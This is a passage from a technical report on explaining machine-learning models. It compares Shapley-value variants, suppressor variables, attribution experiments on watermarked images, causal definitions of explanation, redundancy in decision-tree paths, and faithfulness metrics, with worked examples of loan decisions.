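| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
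| Monthly income | 1 | 1 |
| Annual income | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values (monthly, annual)** | **0.25, 0.25** | **0.5, 0** |

The two functions differ only when annual income alone is known. Someone who learns that annual income is high can infer that monthly income is high too, so the conditional value rises to 1. Setting the annual figure on the form to "high" does not change the monthly figure, so the interventional value stays at 0.5.

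Shapley's dummy axiom allows annual income to get a score of 0.25 even though the model never uses it, because the axiom applies to the value function, and the conditional value function depends on annual income.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the program. Those numbers cause the output, however the features are causally related in the world. To find out what an input contributes, we should imagine setting it and drawing the other inputs from their usual distribution, without conditioning on the value we set. This requires no knowledge of how monthly income, annual income and repayment affect one another outside the computer.

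Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages, but these are difficult to compute, so their widely used software approximated them with averages that ignore correlations between features. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and they warned other researchers not to try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

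### The case for the conditional version

One reason to prefer the conditional version, given by Aas and colleagues, is that it never evaluates the model on an impossible applicant. For example, a model might compute x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂). Since the two incomes always agree, the second term is always 0, and the model gives every real applicant the same output as f = x₁. For the applicant at (1, 1), the interventional scores are 5.5 for monthly income and −5 for annual income. These large numbers come entirely from impossible applicants with a high monthly income and a low annual one, or the reverse. The conditional scores are still 0.25 each.

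Whether this counts against the interventional version depends on whether the model's two input figures could ever disagree. If a typing error made them disagree, the output would be 11 or −10, and someone responsible for the model would want to know that. If they can never disagree, the scores describe behaviour that will never occur.

A second reason is that the data cannot distinguish between some models. The models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 give the same output for every real applicant, so training on those applicants can only produce one rather than another by accident. The conditional scores are 0.25 each for all three. The interventional scores are 0.5 and 0 for the first, 0 and 0.5 for the second, and 0.25 each for the third. Someone who wants to know what information about applicants the decisions reflect has no reason to care which of the three models training produced.

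The information an unused feature carries matters most when the feature is legally protected. A lender can remove ethnicity from a model and still discriminate if the model uses postcode and postcode is closely related to ethnicity. Ferrara (2026) notes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that removing a protected attribute fails for this reason. If ethnicity and postcode coincided perfectly in the lender's records, ethnicity would have an interventional score of 0 and a conditional score of 0.25. The interventional score would be accurate, because the model doesn't use ethnicity, but it could mislead an auditor.

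However, shoe size would also get 0.25 if it coincided with postcode. An auditor can learn from a conditional score that a feature is related to something the model uses, but not whether the model uses the feature itself. The auditor can instead test for the association directly. Ferrara distinguishes two such tests. The first checks whether a ranking of applicants is associated with gender, which it may be because gender is correlated with a relevant qualification. The second checks whether an association remains among people with the same relevant features. In the terms of Raskutti and colleagues, these are tests of marginal and conditional relevance, with gender as the feature and the ranking as the outcome.

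Janzing and colleagues have the better argument if the goal is to explain what the model did with its inputs. It is wrong to give half the credit to a feature that the model never reads. The conditional score can be a reasonable measure of how informative a feature is, but anyone who reports it should state that this is what it measures, because most readers will take it to mean that the model used the feature.

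### A feature that the model needs but that predicts nothing

Unlike the unused copy, which is informative but plays no part in the model, a suppressor variable contributes to the model's output but has no association with the outcome. Suppose a clinic weighs patients in their clothes and separately records the weight of the clothes. Let x₁ be the scale reading and x₂ the weight of the clothes, both in kilograms above average. The model estimates body weight as f = x₁ − x₂. Body weight is the signal and x₂ is the noise, which the model subtracts from x₁ to recover the signal.

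Suppose that a patient's body is 1 kg above or below average, the clothes are also 1 kg above or below average, and all four combinations are equally likely. Clothing weight is then independent of body weight, but without the clothing weight, the model would often be unable to estimate body weight. The reading is exactly average for half of all patients, and these patients are equally likely to have a heavy body and light clothes or a light body and heavy clothes.

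The clothes are therefore marginally irrelevant to body weight. They are also causally irrelevant, because changing clothes does not change anyone's body weight. But they are conditionally relevant, because they add information to the scale reading, and functionally relevant, because the model subtracts their weight.

A patient with a heavy body and light clothes has x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 and an output of 1. The interventional Shapley values are 0 for the reading and 1 for the clothes, so all the credit goes to the input that is unrelated to body weight and none to the input that measures it. This correctly describes the calculation, because the reading was average and the light clothes raised the estimate above average. Using conditional averages does not remove the suppressor either. Neither input alone shifts the expected output for this patient, but together they determine it, so each gets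 0.5. The formal definition of relevance also includes the clothes, because neither input fixes the output without the other.

Suppose this patient wants a lower estimate and learns that the clothes had a score of 1. Wearing heavier clothes raises both the reading and the recorded weight of the clothes, so the estimate stays the same. Overstating their weight on the form would lower it. The score is accurate about changes to the input but useless to someone who can only change what the input measures.

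### Whether important features must be informative

Stefan Haufe and colleagues have argued for more than a decade that this is a serious defect. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), which Haufe co-wrote, summarises the group's position that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. The group calls this the statistical association property and reports that popular attribution methods violate it by regularly assigning importance to suppressors.

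Their case rests on how people use attributions. If some of the important features are suppressors, a scientist who looks among them for causes of a disease will pursue false leads, and a person who wants a different decision will try to change things that have no effect on the outcome. A classifier of animals may use a photographer's watermark, translucent and partly covering the animals, only to subtract it from the picture. A developer who sees that the model uses the watermark may wrongly conclude that it associates the watermark with one kind of animal, and "correcting" the model would then make it worse. Clark and colleagues add that a model might use race or sex only to remove their influence from other features, which could be legally and ethically desirable.

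One can reply that an explanation restricted to associated features would hide part of what the model does. If the clinic's clothes scale breaks, the estimates of body weight become wrong, and an explanation that omits clothes would not help anyone foresee this. A rule that requires every important feature to be associated with the outcome on its own would also exclude both coins, because each is independent of the outcome, although together they determine it completely. A rule that allowed joint association would admit the coins, but also the suppressor, since the clothes and the reading jointly determine body weight.

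The purposes that Haufe's group lists do require information about the target. That is a good reason not to read an attribution as a list of informative features. It is a weaker reason for removing suppressors from an explanation of the model, because engineers and auditors also need to know what the output depends on. Clark and colleagues themselves mention an approach that keeps both kinds of information. It combines a model that uses all the features with a separate statistical test of each feature against the target, and sorts features into four groups:

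| | Associated with the target | Not associated with the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Used by the model** | Scale reading | Weight of the clothes |
| **Not used by the model** | Unused copy of income | Shoe size, if unrelated to income |

The examples are this report's rather than theirs. A single score per feature cannot represent this table, because a high score doesn't show which column the feature belongs in.

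### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Participants in the debate about suppressors assume that attributions at least reflect what a model has learned. Clark and colleagues tested this with three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helped to distinguish them. In the balanced version, the watermark appeared on half of each and was uninformative. The third version had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, on each version, using five random divisions of the data and five random starting points.

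The table shows how well the networks separated dogs from cats. The measure is the probability that a network ranks a random picture of a dog as more dog-like than a random picture of a cat, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
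| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows that the networks trained on confounded data relied on the watermark, because they did much worse once it stopped being informative. The networks trained on balanced data did equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. If attributions reflect what a network has learned, this ratio should be much higher for networks that learned to use the watermark as a clue.

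The ratio was about 2 for pictures with the watermark and about 1 for pictures without it, regardless of the network's training data. Across all the networks, the presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2 or 3 per cent. An edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, also gave higher values to the watermark. Clark and colleagues conclude that the main influence on the attributions was salience, or how strongly something stands out in the picture.

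They then reversed the number code for colours, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones, and trained new networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. But the version of SHAP and one version of relevance propagation now assigned less importance to the watermark than to the same area without it. Integrated Gradients did the same with two of the three kinds of training data. In a second study, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, the researchers changed the brightness of whole pictures. Four of the five methods assigned more importance to brightness in brighter pictures, whether or not brightness had been informative during training.

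Part of this effect arises because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's accumulated derivative by the difference between the pixel's value and its reference value. If the reference is 0, pixels with high values tend to get large scores and pixels near 0 tend to get small ones. Reversing the encoding changes which pixels are near 0, so it changes the contrast with the reference that the scores describe. A user looking at the resulting map of important areas is unlikely to know this.

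The experiment is strong evidence that a feature can have high importance without being informative. It is less direct evidence about whether the outputs depended on the watermark, because the reported results do not include how much each output changed when the watermark was added. The watermark had the highest importance in networks trained without watermarks. This may have been partly correct, because their performance fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had one. But networks trained on confounded data clearly used the watermark differently from those trained on balanced data, and their attributions were so similar that no one could have told the two kinds of network apart from the attributions alone.

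The study used one type of network and the methods' default settings, and other choices might give better results. It also did not control how informative the rest of each picture was, so it does not show that watermarks received more importance than the animals.

### Confident classifications from a few pixels

An earlier experiment looked for inputs that are enough for a model to make its decision, although people can see nothing in them. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Starting from a full picture, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least. They kept the last 5 per cent of the pixels, about 51, and blanked out the rest.

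The networks classified these nearly empty pictures about as well as the originals. One network, ResNet18, classified 94.8 per cent of them correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent of the full pictures. On average, the three types of network tested were slightly more confident about the masked pictures than about the originals. When the researchers kept a random 5 per cent of the pixels instead, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Four people shown 100 of the selected pixel subsets identified an average of 19 per cent, whereas people identify about 94 per cent of the full pictures.

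Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a model finds strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that mean nothing to people. They found it in the larger photographs of ImageNet as well, where a network needed on average only 9 per cent of a picture to be at least 90 per cent confident. For a pizza, those pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

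To test whether networks are simply overconfident about strange inputs, the researchers trained new networks only on the 5 per cent subsets and tested them on subsets of new pictures. ResNet18 reached 95.0 per cent accuracy, so they concluded that the patterns are real regularities in the dataset. This conclusion needs some caution because the procedure that chose the pixels had access to the whole picture and to the first network's prediction, so the pixels' positions could convey that prediction to the new network. New networks trained on randomly chosen pixels reached only about 51 per cent, though this is still far better than guessing.

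The subsets are also sufficient only in a weak sense, because the researchers filled the masked area with one fixed value. The CIFAR-10 explanations that De Palma and colleagues later proved sufficient under small changes to the other pixels kept at least four times as many pixels on average. The networks were different, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a subset that is sufficient with blank surroundings may be far from sufficient when the surroundings can vary. Because one picture can contain many sufficient subsets, finding one does not show that the network ignores the rest of the full picture. The watermark experiment of 2026 supports the claim that image classifiers learn accidental regularities in their data, but it also indicates that common attribution methods do not reliably show which regularities a particular network has learned.

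Carter and colleagues did find signs that these patterns matter in practice. Misclassified pictures had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones. Randomly blanking out a fifth of the pixels during training and testing made the subsets larger. It also raised accuracy on blurred and otherwise corrupted pictures by about 5 to 6 percentage points, but slightly lowered accuracy on normal ones.

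They also conclude that if a model relies on patterns that make no sense to people, a faithful explanation of that model will make no sense to people either, and a method designed to produce sensible-looking explanations will mislead them. This is an objection to judging relevance by what people expect to matter. It doesn't quite answer Haufe's group, since patterns that predict the class are associated with the target and would pass the group's test.

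Carter and colleagues mention a classifier for skin cancer that based its decisions partly on rulers in the photographs. Dermatologists tend to place a ruler beside a mark they already suspect, so rulers were associated with cancer in the data. An explanation that cites the ruler looks like the one that cites the hex for salt dissolving, but the ruler did affect the classifier's output, whereas the hex had no effect on the salt. The explanation is correct, and the model is at fault. Someone who rejected the explanation because rulers have nothing to do with cancer would be discarding evidence that the model should not be used.

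## Causal relevance and the way the model computed its answer

One can test whether a skin-cancer classifier relies on rulers by removing the ruler from a photograph and seeing whether the output changes. On James Woodward's interventionist account, experiments of this kind are the general test of relevance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the account, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. An intervention is an experimental change to C that can affect E only through C, as in a randomized trial.

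An explanation also needs a generalization that we can use to derive the actual outcome from the actual conditions and to answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". For example, Coulomb's law explains the strength of the electric field around a straight charged wire, and we can also use it to calculate what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a loop. The wire's colour is irrelevant because repainting the wire would not change the field.

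### Experiments on a model

An experiment on a machine-learning model can distinguish causal structures that produce the same statistics, which Salmon's statistical model could not do. Suppose shoe size had tracked income perfectly among the first lender's 400 past applicants. A model that uses income and a model that uses shoe size would then fit the records equally well. A single invented application, with a low income, no past default and large shoes, would show which model the lender has, because the income model would reject it and the shoe model would approve it.

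Changing the value in one field leaves the other fields as they were, so any change in the output must come from that field. The experiment shows what causes the model's output, but not what causes borrowers to repay.

Proving that a feature never matters can take far more experiments than proving that it does, which can take just one. On a form with 20 yes-or-no fields, a field is a dummy feature only if flipping it never changes the model's decision under any of the 524,288 settings of the other 19.

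### Rules that cover other cases

The philosopher Buijsman has proposed defining explanation for AI in Woodward's terms. Let b be an algorithm and x its actual input. An explanation of the output b(x) is a generalization G that meets two conditions:

- G(x) is within a chosen margin of b(x).
- For at least one other input x′ with a different output, G(x′) is within the same margin of b(x′).

A bare counterfactual, such as "a higher income would have led to approval", is not enough, because it doesn't generalize. Buijsman argues that counterfactuals help people only when they suggest a rule. For example, one image classifier labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but classified the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. Someone who knows this still can't tell when to expect similar mistakes.

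An experiment by van der Waa and colleagues partly supports Buijsman. Participants who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision did no better than those who saw no explanation, either at identifying the important factor or at predicting the system's behaviour. Participants who saw rules were better at identifying the factor, but no better at prediction.

Buijsman's two conditions do not exclude irrelevant features. The false rule about shoes, "approve if shoes are large and there is no past default", gives the right output for the applicant the first lender approved. It also correctly predicts that the lender would reject this applicant if the form showed a past default. The rule therefore counts as an explanation, although shoe size has no effect on the output. To exclude shoe size, one has to vary each feature separately, as in the example of the wire's colour.

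The true rule is a deeper explanation than the shoe rule by Buijsman's criteria. An explanation is deeper if its generalization is more accurate, covers more cases or uses more abstract variables. The true rule matches the lender's decisions for all eight possible combinations of inputs, and the shoe rule matches them for six. But the two rules give the same answer for almost all past applicants, so the comparison has to include invented applications as well to show much difference in depth.

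### When either input is enough

Woodward's test has trouble with the OR model, the second lender's rule. If an applicant has both a high income and a guarantor, changing either input alone does not change the approval, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says interventionism gives the right answer about John Jones, a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills are irrelevant because he would not become pregnant without them. But if the pills never fail, changing his sex would not change the outcome either, so the same test also rules out his sex, which is the correct explanation.

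Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where either match would burn the forest down. Their solution is to allow other variables to be reset before testing the one in question. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2013), in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, state the definition formally. A set of variables X with actual values x is a weak cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

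1. X does have the values x, and the outcome does occur.
2. There are other variables W, and values w for them, such that when W is set to w:
   - (a) changing X to some other values prevents the outcome
   - (b) keeping X at x still produces the outcome, even if we also hold any of the remaining variables at their actual values.

An actual cause is a weak cause with no smaller part that is also a weak cause.

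For the applicant with a high income and a guarantor, let W be the guarantor field and set it to "none". A low income now leads to rejection and a high income to approval, so the high income is an actual cause. The guarantor is an actual cause by the same reasoning. The two together are only a weak cause, because each is a weak cause alone. Halpern and Pearl call weak causes "sufficient causes" and note that one can add arbitrary facts to them, such as that the first arsonist sneezed. The minimality requirement excludes such facts, and would exclude shoe size from an explanation of a loan decision.

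Resetting other variables can also produce false causes. Suppose a lender approves high earners whose answers to two yes-or-no questions differ. An applicant with a low income answers yes and then no. These answers differ, as required, so the lender rejects the application only because of the income. But if we reset the income to high and the second answer to yes, a first answer of yes leads to rejection and a first answer of no leads to approval. The conditions above therefore count the first answer as a cause of the rejection.

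Halpern's later definition avoids this result. Beckers (2022) explains in *Causal Explanations and XAI* that this definition lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, but allows several variables to change together. A cause is then a smallest set of variables whose change alters the outcome.

| Definition | Causes of approval: high income and guarantor | Causes of rejection: low income, answers differ |
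|---|---|---|
| Change one input, hold the rest fixed | None | Income |
| Eiter and Lukasiewicz's statement of the Halpern–Pearl definition | Income; guarantor | Income; first answer; second answer |
| Halpern's later definition | Income and guarantor jointly | Income |

When no input affects another, the causes under Halpern's later definition are exactly the minimal change sets of formal explainability. The definition allows some inputs to be held at their actual values while others are changed, but this makes no difference here because unchanged inputs keep their actual values anyway.

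### Explanations for someone who already knows the facts

Halpern and Pearl define an explanation relative to what a person knows. The person knows that the outcome occurred and considers several situations possible. A fact explains the outcome if it is a weak cause of the outcome in each of those situations where the fact is true, and no part of the fact meets this condition on its own. The person must also be uncertain whether the fact is true.

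Suppose a clerk knows that the second lender approved an application, but not whether the applicant had a high income, a guarantor or both. "The applicant had a high income" and "the applicant had a guarantor" are each an explanation. The two together are not, because either one is enough for approval. In a variant of the arson case, either lightning or both matches together could have started the fire. If both arsonists dropped a match, each match is a cause, but an explanation has to mention both, because one match alone would not have burned the forest down.

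Most applicants already know what they wrote on the form, so by this definition no fact on the form can explain the decision to them. They don't know the lender's rule. Halpern and Pearl allow part of a causal model to serve as an explanation in such cases. For example, someone who knows that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos for years, but not that asbestos causes lung cancer, needs to learn that it does. This is a good reason to accept Buijsman's requirement that an explanation given to an applicant include a generalization. A list of important features gives the applicant only part of the rule.

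### Advice and the variables it takes for granted

Applicants who act on an explanation change things in the world, where one input can affect another. Beckers illustrates this with a lender who approves an applicant if

income + 5 × savings > 225,000.

The applicant's savings equal 30 per cent of income plus an initial deposit. People with savings above a million also rent a safety deposit box. Beckers distinguishes three ways in which a set of values can be sufficient for approval:

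- **Direct sufficiency.** The values guarantee approval whatever anyone does to the other variables. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient.
- **Weak sufficiency.** The values guarantee approval if nobody interferes with any other variable. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are weakly sufficient, because they produce savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000.
- **Strong sufficiency.** The values guarantee approval if nobody interferes with certain named variables. The same income and deposit are strongly sufficient as long as nobody interferes with the savings.

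An applicant who hears only that this income and deposit are enough might spend 20,000 of the savings. The total would fall to 150,000, and the lender would reject the application. The applicant also needs to know that the savings must stay untouched, which strong sufficiency adds. Direct sufficiency is also safe to rely on, but the applicant would not learn from it that this income and deposit can lead to approval.

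Everyone with a safety deposit box gets the loan, so a method such as Anchors could report the box as the explanation. But renting a box would not get anyone a loan, so the box is not even weakly sufficient.

Advice to rejected applicants also depends on which features are held fixed. Someone with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 needs an income above 100,000 if savings stay the same. If savings rise with income, an income above 85,000 is enough.

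Beckers proves that the three kinds of sufficiency coincide when no input affects another, as when someone edits the fields of a form one at a time. The definition of a sufficient set therefore needs no refinement for questions about the model alone. Advising an applicant also requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances. Beckers assumes that this causal model is available but acknowledges that such models are hard to obtain.

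Beckers also uses possible actions to define actual causes. A value is an actual cause if it belongs to a minimal sufficient explanation that some alternative value would not have improved. Suppose a fire in an office sets off the sprinklers, which put it out. The fire is sufficient for the building to survive as long as the sprinklers work. But it is not an actual cause, because without a fire the building would have survived even if the sprinklers had failed. If the fire counted as a cause, people might conclude from the explanation that they should light fires to protect buildings. If no input affects another, Beckers's actual causes are the members of the minimal sufficient sets, so the high income and the guarantor are both causes.

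### Two decision trees for one function

Even a complete list of a model's outputs does not show how the model computes them. For example, two decision trees can compute the same rule, "male or takes the pills", which outputs 1 if a person will not become pregnant. The sex-first tree outputs 1 for every man and checks for pills only if the person is a woman. The pills-first tree outputs 1 for everyone who takes the pills and checks the sex of everyone else.

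| Person | What the sex-first tree reads | What the pills-first tree reads | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man who takes the pills | Male | Pills | 1 |
| Man who does not | Male | No pills, male | 1 |
| Woman who takes the pills | Female, pills | Pills | 1 |
| Woman who does not | Female, no pills | No pills, female | 0 |

The trees give the same output as each other on every input, so no experiment on the inputs can distinguish them. They therefore have the same minimal sufficient sets, minimal change sets and Shapley values.

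For John Jones, the sex-first tree never reads the pills field, which fits the intuition that his pills have nothing to do with his not being pregnant. His case is another example of preemption, like the standard one in which Billy's rock shatters a bottle just before Suzy's rock arrives.

The Halpern–Pearl definition can handle preemption if we include the tree's internal steps as variables. For the sex-first tree, let q be 1 if the tree reaches the pills test and finds that the person takes them, and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 if the person is male or q is 1. For Jones, q is 0.

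The pills can affect the output only if we reset his sex to female. Condition (b) then requires the output to stay 1 when we hold q at its actual value of 0, but the output becomes 0. Resetting q as well does not help, because the pills can affect the output only through q. The pills are therefore not a cause. His sex is a cause, because changing it to female while holding q at 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

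By the same reasoning, the pills, not his sex, are the cause in the pills-first tree. The definition gives different causes for two programs that compute the same function, but only someone who knows their internal steps can apply it this way.

### Superfluous features on a tree's path

An exact record of what a model did can still contain irrelevant features. For a man who does not take the pills, the pills-first tree tests for pills and then for sex. The fact that he does not take the pills is irrelevant, because the tree also outputs 1 for men who do. It affected which path the tree followed, but not the output.

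People often consider decision trees interpretable because each path can be read as an explanation. One can test a path for redundancy by dropping a feature and checking whether the remaining values still rule out every path to a different output. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives a version of this test whose running time grows with the square of the tree's size.

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* applies such tests to published trees. One predicts whether someone will read an online post. A path that ends in "reads" requires the post to be short, be a follow-up and have a known author. But the tree also predicts "reads" for short posts by known authors that start a new thread, so "follow-up" is superfluous. Being a follow-up even counts against reading, because the tree predicts "reads" for a short post by an unknown author only if it starts a thread.

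Another example comes from a program that searches for optimal trees with few leaves. This tree classifies tic-tac-toe positions by which squares x holds. It outputs 1 in two cases:

- x holds the centre.
- x holds at least one of the top-left and bottom-right corners, and at least one of the other two corners.

One path reads the centre and all four corners, but the bottom-right and top-right corners are enough to determine the output, so the other three features are superfluous. Checking all eight paths by hand shows that six contain at least one superfluous feature. The paths contain 29 features in total, of which 11 (38 per cent) are superfluous. These figures describe a single tree, but the paper reports that redundancy is almost universal in trees produced by different learning programs.

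Better learning programs could not eliminate the problem. Any tree that computes the OR of n inputs must test all of them when they are all 0, because an untested input could be 1. If only the last input tested is 1, the tree follows the same path up to that test, so it tests n − 1 zeros first. The 1 alone guarantees the output. With 20 inputs, 19 of the 20 features on this path are superfluous.

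A set of features can also be sufficient without appearing on the path. If x holds all four corners but not the centre, the tic-tac-toe tree reads only the centre, top-left and bottom-left squares. The other two corners are also sufficient, but the tree does not read them. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* therefore recommends minimal sufficient sets drawn only from the features on the path, here the top-left and bottom-left corners.

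This combined criterion also works for the two pregnancy trees. It gives Jones's sex as the explanation for the sex-first tree and his pills for the pills-first tree. For a man who does not take the pills, it gives his sex for both trees.

### Questions that need evidence from inside the model

If someone asks which inputs guarantee an output, or which changes to the inputs would alter it, the answer should be the same for any two models that compute the same function. For example, an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan does not need to know the order in which the program checks the form.

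Evidence about the model's internal computation is necessary to determine whether it read a particular field for a given applicant, or which of two features, each sufficient on its own, produced the decision. Suppose a lender's program approves anyone with a high income or a favoured postcode. Tests on other applicants can show that postcode sometimes affects the output, but not whether the program read the postcode before approving an applicant who meets both conditions.

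A feature can even be a dummy feature of the function and still help produce every decision. Suppose one rule in a program rejects all women and another rejects all men. The program rejects everyone, so its output never depends on sex. But by Beckers's definition, a woman's sex is an actual cause of her rejection, because it triggers the rule against women. Beckers proposes using such causes to judge whether a model is fair. They also matter to anyone who edits the program, because deleting only the rule against men would leave the program discriminating against women.

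Internal evidence can also help answer questions about the function itself when nobody can test every input. Someone who reads a decision tree may find a branch that none of the tests reached. A neural network usually has no branches to read, because every input enters the calculation every time. To find out which inputs and internal steps matter, researchers have to intervene on the network's internal units as well as its inputs.

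## What faithfulness tests measure

A faithful explanation agrees with what the model does, which can mean its behaviour (the outputs it gives for different inputs) or its internal computation (the steps from input to output). These can require different explanations. For the network that adds in shoe size and then cancels it out with a second unit, an explanation of the behaviour should omit shoe size, but an explanation of the computation has to mention the second unit, because without that unit the network would approve someone with large shoes, a high income and a past default.

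Definitions of faithfulness usually refer to the model's computation. Subhash and colleagues, for example, define a faithful explanation as one that captures the model's true decision-making process. But most tests only involve changing inputs and observing outputs, so they cannot distinguish between the two pregnancy trees.

Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how sensible an explanation seems to people. Sarpong and Commey distinguish what the model does from what a person would do with the same input. Some popular scores for image explanations measure plausibility instead of faithfulness, because they are higher when a heat map overlaps with a box that a person drew around the object. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 people to judge whether a classifier had labelled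 photographs correctly. Three such scores correlated poorly with how well people did when they saw the maps. On everyday photographs, people were right 72.6 per cent of the time with maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the classifier's gradients, and 72.1 per cent of the time with maps from a program that finds conspicuous objects without using the classifier. A map can therefore be about as useful as a real attribution without containing any information about the model.

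### Keeping and removing the cited features

The two most common tests of behaviour come from DeYoung and colleagues, who introduced them in 2020 for models that classify text. Let R be the set of features that an explanation cites, and let s be the model's score for the output it gave, such as the probability of the predicted class. Write keep(R) for the score when only the features in R keep their values, and remove(R) for the score when only the features in R lose them. Then

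sufficiency = s(x) − keep(R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − remove(R).

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the cited features alone preserve the output, while a high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the output falls when those features are removed. Despite the name, even a perfect sufficiency score does not show that R is a sufficient set, because the test uses only one altered copy of the input.

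Suppose we "remove" a feature from the applicant the first lender approved by replacing its value with that of a reference applicant who has a low income, a past default and small shoes. The scores are as follows.

| Cited features | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Income, clean record | 0 | 1 |
| Income, clean record, shoe size | 0 | 1 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
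| Shoe size | 1 | 0 |

An explanation that cites only shoe size does badly on both tests, but adding shoe size to the correct features does not worsen either result. Nor does adding any other dummy feature. Suppose the score s never depends on feature i, and compare the cited set R with R ∪ {i}. The inputs used to compute keep(R) and keep(R ∪ {i}) differ only in feature i, so the model gives them the same score. The same is true of remove(R) and remove(R ∪ {i}). Repeating the argument shows that adding any number of dummy features leaves both results unchanged.

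The proof assumes that replacing one feature does not affect the values of the others. This assumption fails if the test deletes words, because later words move forward and the model may respond to their new positions. It also fails if the test fills in missing features with values that are likely given the ones it keeps. Suppose an explanation cites only the clean record. Among the lender's 400 past applicants, half of those with a clean record got the loan, so the sufficiency score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the explanation also cites large shoes, which predict a high income, the expected output rises to 0.95 and the sufficiency score improves to 0.05, so the test rewards the dummy feature.

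Citing an irrelevant feature that is not a dummy can change the scores, depending on the reference. Suppose the second lender, who requires a high income or a guarantor, approves someone with a high income and no guarantor. An explanation that cites only income gets perfect scores against a reference applicant with a low income and a guarantor. If it also cites the missing guarantor, comprehensiveness falls from 1 to 0, because removing both features produces the reference applicant, whom the lender approves. Against a reference applicant with a low income and no guarantor, also citing the missing guarantor changes neither score.

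### When a superfluous feature costs something

A limit on the number of features an explanation may cite can penalise a dummy feature, because the dummy may take the place of a useful one. If an explanation of the first lender's approval may cite two features, choosing income and shoe size leaves out the clean record, and the sufficiency score is 1 instead of 0. With a limit of three, the explanation can cite all three features and score 0. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of language models with some layers pruned, computes both scores for the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words). If a loan form had 20 fields and the lender's rule used two, a ranking that put those two first would get perfect scores at all five limits, even though eight of the ten fields cited at the 50 per cent limit would be dummies.

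*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) averages over many limits and gives every explanation method the same number of tokens. This makes the comparison fairer but still does not show where an explanation should stop.

Deletion and insertion curves avoid choosing a limit by testing a whole ranking. Let Sₖ be the k highest-ranked features. A deletion curve shows how the score falls as one removes more of them, and an insertion curve shows how it recovers as one restores them to an empty input. With m steps, two common summaries are

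average drop under deletion = (1/m) × Σ [s(x) − remove(Sₖ)]

average score under insertion = (1/m) × Σ keep(Sₖ),

where both sums run from k = 1 to m. High values are good for both. For the approved applicant and the same reference as before, three rankings get these results:

| Ranking | Average drop under deletion | Average score under insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Income, clean record, shoe size | 1 | 2/3 |
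| Income, shoe size, clean record | 1 | 1/3 |
| Shoe size, income, clean record | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Ranking a dummy feature last doesn't lower the result of either test. Ranking it second lowers the insertion result, because the test restores the clean record one step later. It doesn't affect the deletion result, because removing income has already reversed the decision. A ranking test therefore penalises a dummy only when it delays a feature that would have changed the score. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) lists related tests for language models, which measure whether removing the top-ranked token reverses the decision and what fraction of tokens must be removed to reverse it.

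Scores that claim to predict changes in the output are easier to check for dummies. The infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues applies random changes I to the input and compares the change that the attribution predicts with the actual one:

infidelity = E[ (φ₁I₁ + … + φₙIₙ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ].

Suppose feature d is a dummy, and its random changes average 0 and are independent of changes to the other features. Let A be the prediction error without the term φ_d I_d. Since s doesn't depend on feature d, A doesn't either, and the infidelity is E[A²] + φ_d² E[I_d²]. Any nonzero score for the dummy therefore increases the infidelity. If shoe size always changes along with income, however, we can't use infidelity to determine which of them should get the credit. Checking that scores add up to the output is a much weaker test because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, methods designed to have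 this property pass it trivially.

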